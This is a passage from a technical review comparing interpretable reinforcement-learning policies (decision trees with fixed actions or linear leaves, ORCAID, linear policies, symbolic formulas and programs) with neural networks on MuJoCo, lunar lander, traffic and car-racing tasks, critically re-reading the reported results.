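On Pendulum, Ringer and Tokic set the threshold at −200, reasoning that a nearly optimal policy should lose no more than one point per step on average. Their tree failed with a score of −207, but it would have easily passed the benchmark's threshold of −400. The network scored −174, and the tree's returns had a spread of ±212, so the tree may be close to parity with the network even though it missed the −200 threshold.

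A threshold is the right measure if a job has a known requirement. If a robot only has to keep up with a person walking beside it, a gait that is twice as fast may be no more useful. Measuring the performance lost by replacing a network with a tree requires comparing the two. The MuJoCo thresholds are poorly suited to either purpose, since they don't come from any real job and are often far below what networks achieve.

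Whether a tree matches a network's performance also depends on which network it is compared with. The teachers in these studies are publicly available networks and may not be the best trained on each simulated body, so a tree that matches its teacher could still perform worse than the best network.

### Is the tree form to blame?

Decision trees can control walking bodies if enough of them are combined. In *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*, Koirala and Fleming (2024) built policies that add up the outputs of many trees. The first tree roughly predicts the action, and each later tree corrects some of the remaining error. The researchers trained these policies only on recorded data. In one version, training gave more weight to actions that led to high returns.

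The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert network gets 100. The "medium" data came from a partly trained policy and the "expert" data from a fully trained one.

| Body | Medium data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.1 | 90.7 |
| Hopper | 55.0 | 111.4 |
| Walker2d | 79.5 | 108.6 |

With expert data, the summed trees performed about as well as the expert on all three bodies, including the two on which INTERPRETER failed. A policy whose output changes in steps can therefore balance if the steps are fine enough. These policies also didn't need DAgger, which suggests that a model with enough capacity can learn to walk from recordings.

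A sum of trees can be far more compact than a single tree. For the earlier teacher, whose action is the sum of eight state variables, a single axis-aligned tree needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ leaves to stay within 0.1 of the teacher's action. Eight trees, one for each variable, need only 80 leaves each, or 640 in total. Each tree's error is at most 0.0125, so the total error is at most 0.1.

Koirala and Fleming's policies are still not simulatable. To work out one action, a person would have to follow a path through every tree and add up the results. Their experiments show what trees can do without a size limit, which suggests that the limit causes the lower performance on Walker2d and Hopper.

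The evidence on small trees is also limited, because both INTERPRETER and Ringer and Tokic made their trees by copying networks. Marton and colleagues did not report results for SYMPOL on these bodies, and Vos and Verwer tested DTPO only on discrete actions. A small tree trained directly on reward might therefore walk better than any of the copied ones.

There appear to be no results for small trees with fixed actions on the larger MuJoCo bodies. The four-legged Ant has eight torques, and Humanoid has 17. Even a policy that set every torque to its minimum or maximum would have 256 combinations to choose from on Ant and 131,072 on Humanoid, though it might need only a few of them. Humanoid was also the one task on which Seyde and colleagues' restricted networks did poorly when copying unrestricted ones. These are reasons to expect small trees to struggle on the larger bodies.

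Researchers have mostly tested new kinds of tree on smaller problems. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, say that copying a network with CART works well only on simple tasks with few variables and discrete actions. Swimmer is an exception, since its torques are continuous. Their oblique trees match networks on discrete-action tasks with up to 32 inputs, but their continuous-control experiments cover only tasks with few inputs. An earlier version of the work, *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), covers just two continuous-action tasks.

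Decision trees may struggle more because of the fixed action at each leaf than because of the tests at their branches. In earlier work cited in the 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, linear policies solved MuJoCo tasks by computing each torque as a weighted sum of the state variables. A tree with formulas in its leaves could represent such a policy exactly with a single leaf.

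## Do decision trees with linear formulas close the gap?

Paleja and colleagues put linear formulas in the leaves of small trees and trained the trees directly on reward, without a teacher. Each test in their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) compares one state variable with a threshold. The leaf then computes each action as a weighted sum of state variables plus a constant. On six tasks with one or two actions, the best version of the tree did about as well as the best neural network, or slightly better. But fairly small networks also did well on those tasks, so the results don't show how the trees would do on tasks that need a large policy.

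### How an ICCT learns

Each test in an ICCT has the same parameters as a test in the soft trees of Silva and colleagues: a weight for every state variable, a threshold φ and a sharpness α. Unlike those trees, an ICCT hardens its tests every time it chooses an action, both during and after training.

Paleja and colleagues work through a node with two state variables, whose current values are 2 and 3. The weights are 2 and 1, and φ and α are both 1. A soft test would combine both variables, giving 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 6. The ICCT instead makes two hard choices:

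1. It keeps only the variable with the largest weight, here the first, so the sum becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.
2. It passes 3 through the smooth function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻³), which gives 0.95. Because this is above one half, the tree takes the first branch outright.

A reader can write the whole test as "first variable greater than 0.5".

Like SYMPOL, the training program treats both choices as smooth when it calculates derivatives. For the choice of branch, it uses the slope of the smooth function at 3, which is about 0.045. Raising the threshold slightly would therefore lower the smooth output by about 0.045 times the increase, although the hard decision would stay the same.

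To choose the variable, the program turns the weights 2 and 1 into shares of 0.73 and 0.27. This gives even the unused second weight a derivative of about −0.009. If the rewards favour the other branch, gradient descent raises the second weight slightly and lowers the first. Once the second weight is larger, the node tests the second variable instead. An ICCT can thus change which variable it tests while remaining an ordinary tree throughout.

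Each leaf similarly stores a score for every state variable, and its formula uses only the variables with the highest scores. The designer decides in advance how many variables to allow. If none are allowed, the leaf always takes the same action.

One leaf of a trained lander tree applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the spin is above zero. Its formulas use one variable each:

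```
main engine   = 2.1 × tilt + 0.2
side boosters = 9.8 × tilt − 0.5
```

A side booster fires only when the second formula's output is below −0.5 or above 0.5, so one booster fires when the tilt exceeds about 0.10, the other when the tilt is negative, and neither in between. A tree with fixed actions would need two more tests just to reproduce when the boosters fire. The main engine's throttle also rises gradually with the tilt, which fixed actions can only approximate in steps.

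### Six tasks, including four driving tasks

Besides the lander, Paleja and colleagues tested Inverted Pendulum, in which a cart keeps a pole upright for a maximum score of 1,000, and Lane Keeping, in which a car follows a curving lane. In the other three tasks, the policy controls one car among simulated human drivers to keep traffic flowing. The cars drive around a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure-8 with a crossing in the middle.

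The table gives average returns over five training runs, with parameter counts in brackets. The leaf counts are for the trees with fixed actions, two-variable formulas and full formulas (which use every state variable), in that order.

| Task | Leaves | Fixed actions | Two-variable formulas | Full formulas | Smallest network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 32, 4, 2 | 984.0 (125) | 1,000 (29) | 1,000 (13) | 1,000 (79) | 1,000 (79) |
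| Lunar Lander | 32, 8, 8 | 192.4 (157) | 258.4 (101) | 300.5 (165) | 231.6 (110) | 298.5 (68,610) |
| Lane Keeping | 16, 16, 16 | 374.2 (61) | 458.5 (125) | 476.6 (253) | 474.7 (127) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-Lane Ring | 16, 16, 16 | 120.5 (61) | 121.9 (125) | 120.7 (765) | 121.8 (151) | 121.8 (151) |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 16, 16, 16 | 1,271.7 (77) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,248.6 (2,189) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
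| Figure-8 | 16, 16, 16 | 1,003.8 (61) | 1,088.6 (125) | 994.1 (509) | 868.4 (103) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

On each of the six tasks, at least one kind of ICCT beats the best network or comes so close that chance could explain the difference, but no single kind does so on all six. ICCTs with full formulas match the best network on the lander and in Lane Keeping but score 110 points lower on Figure-8, where the standard error of the difference is about 31. ICCTs with two-variable formulas match the best network on Figure-8 but get only 87% of the best network's return on the lander.

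A formula with more variables can do worse. The parameter counts imply that the state has 28 variables on Figure-8 and 66 on the Multi-Lane Ring, mostly describing other cars. Training a full formula means setting a weight for each variable in every leaf, and many of those weights probably only add error.

Formulas had a large gap to close only on the lander and Lane Keeping. Fixed-action ICCTs reached 64% of the best network's return on the lander and 78% on Lane Keeping. On the Multi-Lane Ring, a fixed-action tree with 16 leaves outscored every network, and on the Single-Lane Ring almost every method scored between 120 and 123.

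In the lander task, adding variables to each formula raised the return more than adding leaves did. With eight leaves, the return rose from 190.1 with one variable per formula to 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. When Paleja and colleagues kept two variables per formula and increased the number of leaves from 2 to 32, the return rose only slightly.

### What "up to 33%" is measured against

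The paper's abstract claims that ICCTs match or outperform baselines "by up to 33%" in driving. That figure comes from the Multi-Lane Ring, where the best ICCT had three-variable formulas and scored 1,280.8. The three networks averaged 646.4, 1,239.5 and 1,011.9, for an overall mean of 965.9. The tree's score is 33% above that mean, but only 3.3% above the best network's.

The smaller lead still looks real, since it is nearly five times its standard error. The larger lead depends heavily on networks that trained badly. The biggest network's average has a standard error of 141 over five runs, so some of its runs must have scored far below the others.

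Paleja and colleagues also report that their trees use 300 to 600 times fewer parameters on this task, but that comparison is with the largest network, which has 83,458. The best-scoring network has 3,266 parameters, about 12 times as many as the 269 in the best tree.

### The same tree with different training

The experiments tested several other ways to train a tree, and the training method often mattered more than the formulas. In the next table, the copied trees have fixed actions and learned from the largest network. The last three columns show trees with full formulas. A hardened soft tree and an ICCT have the same form and number of parameters and differ only in how they were trained.

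| Task | Copied without DAgger | Copied with DAgger | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 155.0 | 776.6 | 1,000 | 84.0 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | −285.5 | 184.7 | 289.0 | −126.6 | 300.5 |
| Lane Keeping | −359.0 | 395.2 | 469.7 | −39,826.4 | 476.6 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 123.2 | 121.5 | 120.1 | 97.9 | 120.7 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 503.2 | 1,249.4 | 1,243.8 | 639.6 | 1,248.6 |
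| Figure-8 | 831.1 | 1,113.8 | 1,010.9 | 245.5 | 994.1 |

On five of the six tasks, trees copied with DAgger did much better than much larger trees copied without it. In Lane Keeping, for example, a 16-leaf tree copied with DAgger scored 395.2, while a 256-leaf tree copied without it scored −359.0. A researcher who tried only plain copying could easily have underestimated how well trees can control a car.

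Hardening a soft tree lowered its return on every task, by as much as 40,000 points in Lane Keeping. The ICCT avoids this loss because it never uses a soft test to choose an action. When Paleja and colleagues added random noise to the smooth choices, as a common alternative technique does, the return of the two-variable lander tree fell from 258.4 to 161.7. Hardening then lowered it to 62.3.

Training on reward was not always better than copying. On Figure-8, the fixed-action tree trained by copying with DAgger scored 110 points more than the fixed-action ICCT and matched the best network's score. It had 16 leaves and no formulas.

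### Would a small network have done as well?

On the lander, a tree with 165 parameters matched a network with 68,610. But a network with 222 parameters scored 288.7, 97% of the large network's return, so most of the large network's parameters contributed very little, and the tree's result is less remarkable than the difference in size makes it look.

Lane Keeping is similar. The smallest network has 127 parameters and scored 474.7, within the margin of error of both the largest network and the best tree. On every task Paleja and colleagues tested, a network with at most 3,266 parameters came within about 3% of the largest network or beat it. These results don't support their claim that half of the tasks require networks with over 65,000 parameters to learn effective policies.

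These experiments therefore show that small trees can replace large networks on tasks where small networks can too. They don't show how well trees perform on a task that needs a large policy. None of the six tasks has more than two actions, whereas Walker2d and HalfCheetah have six. Paleja and colleagues expect that harder environments may require larger ICCTs, which could be difficult for users to interpret.

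Among very small models, trees do seem to have an advantage when the state has many variables. On the Multi-Lane Ring, a two-variable ICCT with 205 parameters scored 1,280.4, while a network with 221 scored 646.4. A network this small uses most of its parameters to connect its inputs, because linking 66 variables to three units takes 198 weights. An ICCT can ignore most of the variables once it has learned which ones matter. On the lander, which has eight variables, the two-variable ICCT and the smallest network scored close together, and the network's results varied too much to tell which was better.

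### Why universal approximation doesn't settle the question

Paleja and colleagues prove that ICCTs are *universal function approximators*. For any continuous function on a bounded state space and any error tolerance, some ICCT approximates the function within that tolerance everywhere. They conclude that ICCTs can learn continuous control in any domain, provided the tree has "a reasonable depth".

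The theorem doesn't specify that depth. It holds even for fixed actions, because a tree can always divide the state space into boxes so small that the function barely changes within any of them. Copying a plain sum of eight variables to within 0.1 in this way takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ leaves, as calculated earlier. The theorem also shows only that a suitable tree exists, not that training will find it.

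With formulas, that sum needs just one leaf. Curved functions are still expensive. Suppose the teacher's action is

u = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²,

with each variable again between −1 and 1. In a box with sides w₁, …, w_d, the best linear formula has a worst error of (w₁² + … + w_d²)/8. For a permitted error e, the largest allowed box has equal sides of √(8e/d), so an axis-aligned tree needs at least

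2^d ÷ (8e/d)^(d/2) = (d/2e)^(d/2) leaves.

With e set to 0.1, that is 10 leaves for two variables, 400 for four and 2.56 million for eight. Linear formulas require far fewer leaves than fixed actions would, but the number still grows exponentially. A good policy may be less curved than this, and it doesn't have to be accurate in every state. The eight-leaf lander tree shows that some tasks with eight variables are much easier.

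### ORCAID: slanted tests as well as formulas

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) copied networks into trees with oblique tests and formulas in their leaves. Their nine tasks include Hopper and HalfCheetah, so their experiments come closer than the ICCT experiments to the tasks on which trees did worst.

ORCAID first runs the teacher network and records the states it visits. It groups similar states into clusters, randomly samples new states near the cluster centres, and runs the teacher on each one to get its action. This keeps the most frequently visited states from dominating the data and gives the student examples slightly off the teacher's usual path.

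To choose a test, the program tries many slanted boundaries. For each one, it fits a separate linear regression to the teacher's actions on either side and calculates

(n₁/N) × error₁ + (n₂/N) × error₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples on the two sides, N is their total and each error is a mean squared error. If the best boundary is still not accurate enough, an evolutionary search adjusts it. The program then splits the data and repeats the process on each side.

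The method removes variables from each leaf's formula if their weights are tiny or dropping them barely increases the error. It also merges neighbouring leaves when one formula can serve both. Finally, it runs rounds of DAgger, adding only the states where student and teacher strongly disagree.

For Mountain Car, one resulting policy has two rules. The acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x and v are position and velocity rescaled to between 0 and 1. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that this policy matches the network's performance.

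They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees, which have a fixed action at each leaf, and with Cubist, an older program that learns rules with single-variable tests and linear formulas. They trained all three with DAgger. The next table gives each student's share of its teacher's return, with model size in brackets. The last column gives the mean squared error of the copied actions on new data, in thousandths.

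| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Ordinary tree | Error: ORCAID, Cubist, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 97% (49) | 99% (185) | 17, 22, 20 |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 95% (250) | 93% (1,625) | 24, 21, 37 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 88% (1,161) | 39% (4,099) | 71, 64, 102 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 82% (27) | 85% (848) | 15, 8, 7 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 69% (1,595) | 5% (4,147) | 12, 12, 42 |
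| Reacher | 80% (457) | 81% (4,820) | 56% (3,328) | 3, 2, 7 |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 101% (2,761) | 95% (2,384) | 59, 36, 58 |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 86% (850) | 17% (4,238) | 51, 46, 56 |
| HalfCheetah | 78% (3,215) | 85% (7,500) | 47% (6,032) | 51, 42, 72 |

Formulas seem to account for most of the gain in return. Cubist has formulas but no slanted tests, yet on Hopper it keeps 86% of the teacher's return, while the ordinary tree keeps 17%. The lander and HalfCheetah show similar jumps. Adding slanted tests mainly makes the model smaller, except on Inverted Double Pendulum, where a cart balances a pole with two links. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that small errors in the action greatly affect stability there, which would also explain why fixed actions do so badly.

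The size comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary trees. For each of their leaves, the measure counts every state variable and every test on the path to that leaf. An ordinary Mountain Car tree with eight leaves therefore has a size of 40, although it can be written out with only 22 items: a variable and a threshold for each of seven tests, and eight actions. But this can't explain differences as large as those on Swimmer or the lander.

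Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also say that ORCAID represents the teacher more accurately than the other methods do, but in their results Cubist has a lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks and the same error on another. ORCAID's advantage is that it gets a similar return from a smaller model.

Accuracy was a poor guide to return. On Hopper, the ordinary tree had only 10% more error than ORCAID but earned less than a fifth of the return. On Inverted Pendulum, a Cubist model with one linear rule and a size of 4 averaged 101% of the teacher's return, while the four-rule model in the table had half the error but averaged 82%. Both results vary a lot.

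### Where ORCAID falls short

ORCAID clearly matches its teachers only on Mountain Car and Inverted Double Pendulum. Its results on Inverted Pendulum vary too much to tell. On the other six tasks it falls 8% to 22% short, more than chance would explain.

Some of this shortfall comes from training the tree to copy a teacher. Paleja's team trained a two-leaf tree with simpler tests on reward instead, and it got a perfect score on Inverted Pendulum. ORCAID's training steps also matter. On Swimmer, a two-level tree kept 90% of the teacher's return with the full method, 83% with fixed actions in place of formulas, and 72% without the DAgger rounds.

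The Hopper result is the most encouraging one for small trees. INTERPRETER's trees failed to control Hopper, but ORCAID reached 89% of its teacher's return with at most 16 regions. Even a tree with a single slanted test and a set of formulas on each side reached 72%. Part of both figures probably comes from the bonus Hopper gives for staying up.

HalfCheetah was harder. ORCAID kept only 18% of the return with one test and 75% with five levels of tests, or at most 32 regions. A sixth level, with a size of 3,215, brought it to the 78% in the table, though a more detailed table in the same paper gives 84% for that model. INTERPRETER had the opposite pattern. This disagreement weakens the idea that small trees do badly mainly when controlling bodies that can fall, but the two studies used different teachers. ORCAID's nine tasks do not include Walker2d, where the evidence against small trees is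 strongest.

### Is a tree with formulas still readable?

Vos and Verwer object that the linear functions in ICCTs' leaves, which let the models be small and still perform well, also make them harder to interpret. A reader can see from a fixed-action leaf exactly what the controller does throughout the leaf's region. With a formula, the action changes from state to state, and the reader has to work out what values each variable can take in that region.

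On the lander, a balanced fixed-action tree with 32 leaves requires five tests per decision and then a lookup of two numbers. The eight-leaf tree with full formulas requires three tests and 16 multiplications. Of its 165 parameters, 144 are in the formulas.

Paleja and colleagues accept part of this objection. They rank their trees as less interpretable the more variables the formulas use, and say a formula with a large number of variables would not be interpretable. In their user study, people found ICCTs easier to work through than neural networks, but the study did not include fixed-action trees, so it doesn't answer Vos and Verwer's point.

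A reader can sometimes understand the regions without following all the arithmetic. One of ORCAID's Swimmer policies has two regions, and the formula for the first torque in one of them uses seven of the eight state variables. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues could still identify that region from its largest weights as the power stroke, when the body is folded and pushes itself forward, and the other as the recovery. But the largest weights give only an outline of the policy, not the actual torques. Their broader evidence on readability comes from six language models that scored the policies, and they leave a study with people for later.

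Shortening the formulas to meet this objection affects performance differently depending on the task. On the Multi-Lane Ring, limiting each formula to two variables raised the return. On the lander, two-variable formulas passed the solved threshold of 200, but only the full formulas matched the best network.

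## Can linear policies, equations and programs match neural networks?

A *linear policy* is a tree with a single leaf that has a linear formula for each action. Researchers have also built policies from short equations and small programs. If these do well at walking and running, where trees with fixed actions fail, the performance gap is a problem with those trees rather than with readable models in general.

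There is less evidence on linear policies, equations and programs than on decision trees. Saulières lists 27 works on decision-tree policies, 8 on programs and 6 on equations.

### Linear policies on simulated bodies

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies on the MuJoCo bodies. Each policy is a = Mx, where x is the list of state variables, a is the list of torques, and M is a table of weights with a row for each torque and a column for each variable.

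Training starts with every weight at zero. In each round, the program generates several random tables δ of the same size as M. For each one it runs an episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It then updates M:

M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ.

Here r₊ and r₋ are the returns of the two episodes, α is a step size, b is the number of random tables used in the update, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. If adding a table gives a return of 900 and subtracting it gives 700, M moves towards that table.

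The basic method is at least 50 years old. Mania and colleagues made three changes to it. They divided by σ, because returns vary much more late in training and would otherwise cause huge steps. They rescaled the state variables to similar ranges, and could not train the two-legged Humanoid without doing so. They also ignored the random tables for which neither episode went well.

The next table compares their policies with networks trained by Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), using approximate scores from published graphs. The linear scores in the third column are averages over three training runs. The last column gives the score of the best linear policy across all runs and training settings.

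| Body | Training steps | Linear policy | SAC network | Best linear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 5,146 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 6,722 |

The linear policies did at least as well as the networks on Hopper and Walker2d, the two bodies that INTERPRETER's small trees could not control. On HalfCheetah they earned less than half the network's return. Their average there was almost identical to the 5,023 that Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf tree scored, possibly on a different version of the simulator. A linear policy with 102 weights thus did about as well as a tree with up to 1,023 tests, which suggests that the tree's fixed actions, rather than readability in general, caused much of its shortfall.

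Good linear policies can be hard to find. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training 100 times for each body, about 70% of the runs succeeded on most bodies, but only 20% did on Walker2d. The best Walker2d policy scored nearly three times the average in the table, so a typical search result is weak evidence of how well the best linear policy can do. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), which used a similar search to learn linear policies from demonstrations, reports reasonable results on MuJoCo bodies in general, but not on Ant or Humanoid.

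The best linear policy for Humanoid scored 11,600, the highest return that Mania and colleagues had seen reported. But as on Walker2d, part of that score is a bonus for staying up, worth up to 5,000 on Humanoid. The bonus led the search to keep finding policies that stood still, so the researchers had to remove it during training.

In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) argues that the simulated walking benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning reasonable ways to walk. If he is right, the success of linear policies on them is weak evidence that these policies could control a real walking robot. The case for black boxes is also weaker, since a neural network's high score could have the same cause.

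There appears to be no direct comparison between these linear policies and today's best networks. On HalfCheetah, the more recent networks in Ringer and Tokic's experiments scored 8,898 and the best linear policies scored 6,722. The corresponding scores were 3,917 and 11,389 on Walker2d, and 355 and 365 on Swimmer. This comparison is rough because the simulator versions differ, and these networks may not be the best available. It suggests that linear policies match networks on Swimmer but still trail them on HalfCheetah. The Walker2d result is harder to interpret because the linear score is the best of many runs.

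### Is a table of weights readable?

HalfCheetah has 17 variables and 6 torques, so its linear policy has 102 weights. Rescaling the variables adds one constant per torque when multiplied out. A patient person could calculate one action by hand. Humanoid has 376 variables and 17 torques, so its policy has 6,392 weights, which would take about an hour and three-quarters to read at one per second.

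Each weight is the amount by which the torque changes when that variable rises by one unit, and it is the same in every state. It is much harder to see how the body will move. Mania and colleagues found Humanoid policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. All of them had the same form, and it's doubtful that anyone could use the weights to tell which policy produced which gait without running the simulator. A linear policy for a large body can therefore meet the definition of a simple model and still be of little use to a reader.

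### Searching for short equations

An equation can leave out most of the variables and combine the rest in more ways than a weighted sum. For the lander, someone could write

main engine = −10 × (height + vertical velocity) − 1.

This fires the engine in the same states as the slanted test in the hand-written controller, and the throttle also rises as the situation becomes more urgent.

Such formulas are hard to find. With 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³ sequences of ten symbols, though many are not valid formulas. *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) introduces Deep Symbolic Policy, a method that trains a neural network to generate formulas. The network chooses one symbol at a time, based on the symbols already chosen. The method tests each finished formula on the task, then adjusts the network to make formulas like the best ones more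 likely.

The search for formulas is much harder when a policy must control several actions. If each of six torques had 1,000 candidate formulas, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations to test together but only 6,000 formulas to test separately. Deep Symbolic Policy therefore starts with a trained neural network that controls every action. It finds a formula for the first action while the network controls the others, holds that formula fixed, and moves on to the next action. The final policy contains no network, but the search needs a trained one when the task has several actions.

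Landajuela and colleagues report that their formulas outperformed seven deep-learning algorithms in average rank and in average normalised return across eight environments. This is strong evidence that short formulas can be reliable controllers, but it doesn't show that they match the best network on each task, because a policy can have the highest average without coming first on any task. Suppose a formula earned 90% of the best return on all eight tasks, while each network earned 100% on half of them and 50% on the rest. The formula would have the highest average even if, on each task, at least one network scored higher.

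Later methods try to do without the trained network. *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* calls dependence on pre-trained networks inefficient and proposes learning the formulas by gradient descent. In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) evolve the formulas by repeatedly altering and recombining the more successful ones. They also add memory through extra variables that change over time according to their own equations. They report that these policies perform comparably to black boxes on a variety of control tasks, including some where formulas without memory fall short.

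Treating actions separately can cause problems when they share limits. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which replaces neural networks that manage mobile-phone radio equipment, learns a separate symbolic policy for each action to keep the search manageable. It then needs another module to enforce the physical limits on the actions jointly, and anyone checking the system has to understand that module as well as the policies.

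Harder tasks also seem to need longer formulas. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives formulas for playing video games with discrete actions, and reports that harder games required more complex expressions and information about more objects.

### Programs that drive a racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, learned programs for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy reads 29 sensors and sets two continuous actions, acceleration and steering. Rudin and her co-authors cited this work when they wondered whether a good sparse policy always exists.

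The researchers first write a *sketch*, a grammar that specifies which programs the search may consider. Theirs allows if-statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search has to find the sensors, targets, weights and conditions. In plainer notation, one of the acceleration programs it found is:

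```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

If the car is on the centre line and its engine speed is steady at 0.42, the result is about 0.08, a gentle push towards the target. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term contributes −0.49 and the result is about −0.41, so the program eases off before it overshoots. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

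The search uses a trained network as a teacher. It looks at programs similar to the current one and picks the one whose actions are closest to the teacher's in a set of recorded situations. As in DAgger, it then lets that program drive and has the teacher label the new situations. It repeats this until the return stops improving.

The programs were slower than the network. On CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap, 13% more than the network's 54.3. On Aalborg, it took 158.9 seconds, 45% more than the network's 109.7. The gap on the easier track looks smaller when measured by reward, since the program earned 97% of the network's average reward per step.

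The programs' steering varied less than the network's, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. Verma and colleagues use standard deviation as a measure of smoothness, although it measures how widely the steering varied over a lap, not how suddenly it changed. A plot of part of one race does show the network's steering swinging much more than the program's.

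### Do programs transfer better to new tasks?

Verma and colleagues also tested the policies on four tracks not used in training. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, and changed the reward to test this. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward at each step is

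v(β − |d|),

where v is its speed and d its distance from the centre line. With the original setting of β = 1, going faster increases the reward as long as d is below 1. With β = 0.5, going faster reduces the reward once d exceeds 0.5, so a network learns to drive more cautiously.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
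| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

Changing the reward made most of the successful networks transfer, so transfer doesn't require a program. The cautious networks were also faster than the program on Aalborg and both of its test tracks.

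Speed may not fully explain this, however. On CG-Speedway-1, the program was 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and still transferred to both new tracks. Most of the cautious training runs also failed to produce a network that could finish a lap. Programs may therefore combine speed and reliability better on the easier track, although the evidence comes from only three programs.

On tasks with discrete actions, much of the difference in performance between programs and networks seems to come from their inputs. In Karel, an agent moves around a grid, and earlier work had found that programs trained on small grids transferred better than networks to 100 × 100 grids. The programs could only test the cells next to the agent, while one of the networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, plus the agent's last action.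 It got perfect scores on the large grid in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. On the fifth task, both almost completely failed.

Results were less clear in a test on leaving a tight parking space. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. But on average, the networks solved 18% of the cases and the programs 16%.

*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* reports a transfer test that is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A formula learned on one *Adventure Island* game scored 1,950 on another without further training, while its teacher network never scored more than 150. But the formula relied on a separate module to detect objects on the screen, and that module may explain much of the higher score.

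Rajabpour and colleagues argue that benchmarks should use tasks where programs have a more fundamental advantage, such as tasks that need an organised memory. Their example is a large maze with few walls, where the agent sees only nearby cells. They used FunSearch, in which a language model, here Qwen 2.5-Coder, repeatedly writes programs and a computer scores them. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that keeps a queue of places to explore. The program solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 perfectly, while a network with memory averaged a return of about 0.1 out of 1 on both.

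This result comes from one run on one discrete task, and the language model's training data probably contained many examples of breadth-first search. The program also assumes the agent can jump between distant cells as it works through the queue, which a robot can't do. The experiment shows that a language model can supply a readable algorithm that a network fails to learn from rewards, but provides no evidence on continuous control.

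### Programs trained without a teacher

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, trained programs without a teacher by blending many possible programs into one smooth policy that gradient descent can train. Their method ends by keeping only the most probable program, which can cause the same kind of drop in performance as hardening a soft tree. In a maze navigation task with a four-legged Ant, this step reduced the return from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224.

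Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, make the blend narrow down to one program during training. They penalise its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible program structure. The entropy is zero when one structure has all the probability. If H has fallen to 0.01 by the end of training, the discarded structures have at most 1% of the probability between them, so removing them should change little.

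The resulting programs are chains of if-statements, each testing a weighted sum of the state variables. They are therefore a kind of oblique tree. The program for CartPole has just one test:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × cart position − 2.1 × cart velocity
         − 6.6 × pole angle − 2.3 × pole velocity > 0:  push left
else:                                                  push right
```

A linear formula that chooses between two extreme actions gets the maximum score of 500. The next table compares the method with networks trained by PPO, with results averaged over three runs.

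| Task | Actions | PPO network | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | discrete | 500 | 500 |
| DoorKey | discrete | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | discrete | 283 | 260 |
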